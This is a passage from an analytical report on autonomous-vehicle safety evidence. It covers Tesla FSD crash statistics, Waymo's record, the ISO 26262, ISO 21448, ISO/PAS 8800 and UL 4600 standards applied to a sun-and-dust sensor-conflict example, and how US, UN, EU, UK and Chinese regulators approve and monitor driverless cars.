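Interventions are also a poor proxy for crashes. Their frequency depends on how the car drives, how readily the driver takes over, and which takeovers the company classes as critical. Drivers who have come to trust the system may intervene less even if it makes the same mistakes. Version 15 also monitors the driver's attention less strictly in the faster driving modes, which could change the intervention rate.

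Tesla's October safety report gives 6.0 million miles per major collision with FSD engaged, over a 12-month period before version 15. If the claimed 25-fold improvement applied to crashes, the rate would fall to one major collision per 150 million miles. Confirming that by the 3/n rule would take about 450 million miles without a major collision.

Tesla's statement that FSD is nine times safer than a human is based on the same report, which puts the average US driver at 660,000 miles per major collision. Teslas that people drove themselves, with the active safety features on, went 2.0 million miles per major collision. That is a fairer comparison, and it reduces FSD's advantage to a factor of three. Some of the remaining advantage may exist because drivers choose when to use FSD and can switch it off when the road becomes difficult. A supervising human also prevents some of the collisions,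 so the FSD figure measures the driver and the software together rather than the software alone.

Nobody independent has audited these figures. In June, in a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) published, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal set out several objections, drawing on a Reuters investigation:

- Tesla compared its own airbag crashes with a federal category of crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which includes many milder ones.
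- It compared recent Teslas with an average US car that is much older and has fewer safety features.
- It counts a crash only if FSD was active within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. A driver may take over just before that window because of something the software did.
- A severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it.

The five-second window still applied in the October report. The letter also notes that NHTSA does not require companies to submit their mileage, so the agency could not calculate Tesla's crash rate from the crash reports it collects. NHTSA's investigation EA26002 concerns warnings in poor visibility and does not verify Tesla's statistics.

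Version 15 may well be a large improvement. Its release notes list better detection of road debris and avoidance of deep standing water, the kinds of rare hazard that Waymo's cars have handled badly. Tesla gives no test results for either.

### Whether overall harm is the right test

Waymo responds to its recalls by pointing to its overall record, which is a serious argument. If the rates that IIHS measured still held, human drivers would have about 300 injury crashes in 200 million miles and Waymo's cars about 56. A regulator who had kept the cars off the road until they could handle every flood and closed lane would have spared an empty car in San Antonio but, at those rates, allowed more than 200 additional injury crashes. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, wants the technology "judged by consistent data collected over millions of miles" rather than by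 isolated incidents, according to Smart Cities Dive.

The calculation assumes that each robotaxi mile replaces a human one, which is untrue when a car drives empty to its next passenger. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit. But the difference is large enough that a moderate number of empty miles would not eliminate the benefit.

Critics writing in Streetsblog, a US site on street safety, accept the IIHS result but dispute what follows from it. A car can be safer on average and still cause a serious problem in an exceptional situation. Many such problems are not counted in crash rates, such as when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance or passes a school bus without hitting anyone. In July NHTSA's head warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they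 may not detect smoke* (2026). The Streetsblog article proposes that developers identify high-risk exceptions in advance and demonstrate what the car does in each, including when its confidence drops.

No developer can demonstrate how a system handles every exception, and driving tests don't require learners to drive through smoke. But unlike a learner's mistake, a robotaxi fault can affect a whole fleet. Engadget reported that a malfunction in Wuhan stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road.

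The two sides are partly answering different questions. The average is the right test of whether Waymo's existing service has reduced injuries, and there is strong evidence that it has. But it is a poor guide to what happens when the service expands, because it applies only to the mix of roads, weather and software that produced it. The IIHS figures included no driverless freeway miles, and within two years of the study period, closed freeway lanes had led to two recalls and a ban. Companies could narrow this gap in the evidence by publishing mileage for each software version, broken down by road type, weather and visibility, and the number of times their sensors disagreed.

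## What rules and standards require before deployment

Companies do not have to show US federal regulators how a driverless car behaves when its sensors conflict before it carries passengers. European Union law comes closer to requiring this because it includes low sun glaring into cameras among the situations relevant to approval, but the manufacturer first selects which conditions to examine.

Low sun with dust in the air is a useful test of the rules. Suppose a driverless taxi heads west shortly before sunset while the wind blows dust across the road, and every sensor is working as its supplier intended. The sun whitens the camera image. The lidar's light scatters off the dust, so the lidar registers something solid 30 metres ahead, while the radar shows an open lane. The lane may be open, or the radar's software may have filtered out a stationary lorry as background.

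### The safety case

Several of the rules and standards rely on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. The argument starts from a broad claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. For the taxi, the broad claim might be that it does not hit stationary vehicles when sun and dust degrade its sensors. That would depend on at least four smaller claims:

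- The taxi recognises within half a second that its camera is dazzled.
- It does not dismiss the lidar's detection because of a radar that filters out stationary objects.
- It slows to a speed at which it can stop within the distance it can still observe.
- It begins braking early and gently enough for the car behind to react.

An assessor can then challenge each claim separately. Track tests might support the first claim, but only for the kinds of dust tested. The second claim is hard to establish for a trained network, because engineers cannot tell from its weights how it will treat the lidar. The developer has to support that claim with many tests or add a separate check that enforces it.

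A developer can also avoid the broad claim by excluding dusty low sun from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to drive. Low sun is fairly easy to exclude, because a clock and a map are enough to calculate when the sun will shine straight into the camera. Dust is harder to exclude, because a passing lorry can raise a cloud within a second. The developer must therefore show that the taxi can detect the dust and stop safely using sensors that the dust has degraded.

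### Four standards and one dusty road

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in situations where the malfunction matters, and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. These ratings determine a safety level from A to D. At level D, the strictest, the usual target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours.

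ISO 26262 covers faults such as a frozen camera or a broken lens washer, but not a working camera facing the sun. If the taxi met dusty low sun once in 1,000 hours, those conditions would occur 100,000 times as often as the hardware target allows dangerous failures. An assessor would therefore learn very little about the taxi's behaviour in the dust from even excellent ISO 26262 results.

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise without any fault. A triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes a weakness in the design and leads to hazardous behaviour. In the example, the triggering condition is low sun with dust, and the weaknesses are the camera's sensitivity to glare, the lidar's sensitivity to particles and the radar software's treatment of stationary objects. Once developers have identified a triggering condition, they estimate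 the risk, change the design or restrict its use, and test the result. They must also search for hazardous conditions they do not yet know about.

This standard addresses sensor conflict most directly, but the developer sets the criteria for acceptable risk. The number of combinations is another difficulty, since 50 individual conditions form 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 groups of three. A developer could pass separate tests for low sun and light dust, because the lidar works in low sun and the camera still works in light dust, but miss that the two conditions together impair both sensors.

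ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification (PAS) published in December 2024, applies safety engineering to machine learning in vehicles. A PAS has a lower status than a full ISO standard. Developers specify what the trained component must do and what its data must contain, then gather evidence that the remaining errors are acceptable. In the example, they would have to ask whether the data include scenes with low sun and dust, both with and without a lorry in the dust. For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, much of the data comes from the simulator, so they would also have to ask how the simulator models dust.

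UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the US safety organisation UL, is a standard for safety cases. Its principal author was Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who asked where Waymo's "ground truth" was. The standard lists subjects that a safety case must address and calls for independent assessment, but it does not set a minimum test mileage or a pass mark for driving. It also calls for developers to measure on the road whether their assumptions hold. If the taxi's safety case assumed one dusty sunset in every 1,000 hours and the fleet encountered one in every 100, the developer would have to revise the argument.

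A company can follow all four standards carefully and still overlook the combination of low sun and dust. But the standards make such an omission easier to find, because an assessor can ask for the list of triggering conditions and check whether it includes the two together. In the United States, no federal rule requires developers of driverless cars to follow these standards.

### Who examines the evidence

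The legal regimes differ most in whether an official examines the evidence before the car goes into service.

| Regime | Who examines evidence before use | Simulation results | After a software update |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal law | Nobody routinely; NHTSA can investigate afterwards | No federal requirement | No prior approval |
| UN Regulation 185 | The national approval authority | Accepted if the tools meet credibility criteria | The manufacturer must maintain an update process |
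| European Union | The approval authority or its technical service | Accepted and judged by set criteria | Changes that affect the approval go back to the authority |
| United Kingdom, Automated Vehicles Act | The government | Left to detailed rules under the Act | The vehicle must keep meeting the Act's self-driving test |
| China | The industry ministry | Used alongside track and road tests | Automated-driving updates need approval |

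Most of these rules concern systems that perform the whole driving task. Driver assistance systems, including Tesla's FSD (Supervised), are a separate category. Under the UN regulation on driver assistance systems, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the driver remains responsible.

### Self-certification in the United States

NHTSA sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. The agency can check compliance afterwards, as Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains. The standards cover matters such as brakes, lights and mirrors. None sets performance requirements for automated driving, although Streetsblog reports that NHTSA said in July 2026 it was speeding up work on the first such requirements.

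A driverless car with a steering wheel and pedals needs no special federal approval. Its manufacturer certifies that the brakes and lights meet federal standards, but no federal standard covers the driving policy. States can require more. California issues permits for testing and deployment, which let it bar Waymo's cars from its freeways in November.

Federal law becomes stricter when a manufacturer removes the manual controls. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, two-seat cars with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's certification that the cars met all applicable standards. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and examines the process and technical data behind the certification,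 including how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards do not apply to the car.

Tesla could have applied for an exemption, which allows a manufacturer to sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year that do not fully comply. Zoox applied for one and began commercial service in July, according to Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit*. Protos also notes that such an audit is not an allegation of misconduct. But Michael Brooks, who directs the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told IBTimes Australia that he saw no reasonable interpretation under which the Cybercab could comply (*NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi Hours After Austin Launch*).

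The audit, as NHTSA describes it, centres on certification and the missing controls. It could find that Tesla needed an exemption without examining how the Cybercab drives into low sun. The eight rule changes NHTSA began over the past year have a similar focus. They include changes to the standards on brake pedals, windscreen wipers, lighting and mirrors. The existing standards stay in force until the agency finishes. Relaxing the wiper rule for a driverless car would make sense, but it would not by itself require a way to keep the camera lenses clean.

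Federal performance standards could address driving directly, but they are unlikely soon. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Is NHTSA Investigating Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxis?*, a consortium called A2SCEND has three years and $5 million to help develop them. NHTSA is also updating its guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases, work zones and advanced testing methods. The agency is taking comments until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarises UN papers on vehicle regulation. The guidance will be voluntary, so a company could leave sensor conflict out of its safety case, or have no safety case, without breaking a federal rule.

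### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted two parallel texts on automated driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a separate agreement whose members include the United States, Canada and China, and it becomes binding only when a country writes it into national law, as Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains. In January, NHTSA asked the public in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) whether the draft conflicted with existing US standards and how it might affect innovation.

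As of December 2026, Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the contracting parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

Under the new rules, a manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding and handling hazards throughout the vehicle's life. It must also submit a safety case and show that its system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. In March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the texts rely more on these elements and on later monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

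In the dusty-road example, much therefore depends on the manufacturer's safety case and the examiner's questions. The draft guidance covers critical situations and confirmatory tests, so an examiner has grounds to ask about low sun. But the United Kingdom told the drafting group in September that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific provision for assessing them, so examiners in different countries could check a manufacturer's compliance with them in different ways, or hardly check it at all.

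WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers may use simulation together with track and road tests if their virtual tools meet credibility criteria. The UN is still working out how to judge credibility. GlobalAutoRegs records that participants at a workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones in vehicle rules generally left open the levels of credibility, the safety margins and the qualifications that authorities need. For the taxi, an examiner would have to ask how often the simulated camera and lidar fail together.

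The rules assume that the software does not change how it drives by learning in the vehicle. Wayve's 2018 test car would not have met this assumption, because its on-board computer updated the policy between drives. Under this assumption, a reinforcement-learning policy can change only when the company retrains it and sends out an update.

The other concerns systems in which a single network does everything from perception to decisions. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the group identify the problems these systems raise, discuss whether they need separate requirements, and then consider amendments. Its paper mentions the difficulty of seeing how the network decides, reproducing its behaviour, and finding the cause of an accident. These problems would all make it harder for an examiner to find out why the taxi had ignored its lidar.

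The Netherlands has proposed a management system for AI that would regulate how a company handles its data, training, testing and changes. The proposal aims to avoid a new approval for each model update. This is practical, since a company that updates its software every five weeks would otherwise need about ten approvals a year. But the system would not be enough unless it required the company to repeat its sensor-conflict tests on every retrained version.

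### Approval in the European Union, Britain and China

European approval rules for driverless systems predate the UN regulation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is in force, and its current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. The original text covers fully automated vehicles in a predefined area, on a predefined route or in a car park, which can include a robotaxi service but not a private car that drives itself anywhere.

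Of all the legal texts, this one comes closest to covering the dusty-road case. Its definition of critical scenarios includes improbable environmental conditions, such as "low sunlight glaring cameras". It also separates functional safety, which concerns malfunctions, from operational safety, which covers missed detections and disturbances such as fog and sunlight when no part has failed. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are divided in the same way. The manufacturer's application must set out the nominal, critical and failure scenarios it has selected and explain how the design stays safe under these operational disturbances.

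The definitions do not mention sensors that contradict each other, though a thorough examiner could raise the subject under operational safety. The regulation is less clear about how much the manufacturer must prove. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle "in comparable transportation services and situations". A manufacturer could argue that a taxi that always fails when the sun is low and the air is dusty still passes, because those moments add almost nothing to its overall risk. An authority could answer that those conditions are themselves a situation and need their own comparison with human drivers. The wording allows both readings, but the second protects much better against rare failures.

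Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs government authorisation before it can operate as self-driving. It must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and the principles for judging this must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves the detailed requirements to later rules, so it does not specify what a company must show about how its vehicle handles conflicting sensor inputs. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with pilot services from spring 2026.

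China approves vehicle models before sale, and its industry ministry has required approval for over-the-air changes to automated-driving functions since 2021. In January 2026, China's delegate told the UN working group that the country's corresponding regulation is based on the draft global text, with additional and more detailed provisions. These provisions could explicitly require a sensor-conflict test, but the delegate's summary does not indicate whether they do.

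### Approval first or monitoring afterwards

The best argument for approval before deployment is that monitoring can detect a failure only after it has happened on the road. Suppose a robotaxi encounters a stationary lorry in dust and low sun once every 10 million miles and hits it every time. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have this crash about once every two and a half weeks. Regulators would learn of the fault from the first crash, and every other car in the fleet would have the same fault. A developer with a dust machine, a low-angled lamp and a dummy lorry could probably find it on a closed track in an afternoon.

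Approval is less effective against hazards that nobody has thought of. An examiner who works from a safety case mostly sees what the company chose to include, and may lack the staff or expertise to notice what is missing. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, published by FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the UN rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation" of the technology, and the same is true of any approval.

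Supporters of self-certification can argue that human drivers would injure people while a safer fleet waited for approval. Roads also contain hazards that no regulator would have included in a test, and a company can correct its software faster when it does not need permission. This is a strong argument for a developer with a long record, but a new developer has no record to show that delay would lead to deaths.

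Self-certification also depends on having a standard to certify against and effective monitoring afterwards. US law currently has no standard for automated driving systems, so self-certification does not cover them. Monitoring is limited too. In a notice, NHTSA asked to continue its crash reporting for another three years, with requirements it says it has streamlined to reduce the burden on companies. Enforcement can also be slow. Koopman told IBTimes Australia that a dispute over Tesla's reading of the standards could take regulators years to resolve while the cars stay on the road.

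The UN framework would collect more data, because manufacturers must promptly report critical events, including collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operational design domain, and submit safety data every year. The vehicles must also support remote termination, so a company could disable the system across its fleet after a first crash in dust.

The European Commission has tested measures that might warn regulators of danger before a crash. It used data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to examine how well the distance to the vehicle ahead separates crashes from normal driving. The measure scored 0.883, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen normal drive about 88 per cent of the time. But a car that calculates this distance from its own sensors will record a long, safe gap if those sensors miss that vehicle. Logs of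 disagreement between sensors would be a better warning in that case, if at least one sensor has detected something.

There is a stronger case for requiring a limited demonstration before driverless service begins. A regulator could require each company to show how its car behaves in a short list of foreseeable sensor conflicts, including low sun through dust with and without an obstacle, and to repeat the tests whenever it retrains the network. An independent assessor should choose some of the conditions without telling the company in advance, so that the company cannot tune the policy to the test. This would delay a competent developer by days rather than months. The tests would not cover conflicts missing from the list, so companies would still have to record and report new ones as their cars encounter them.
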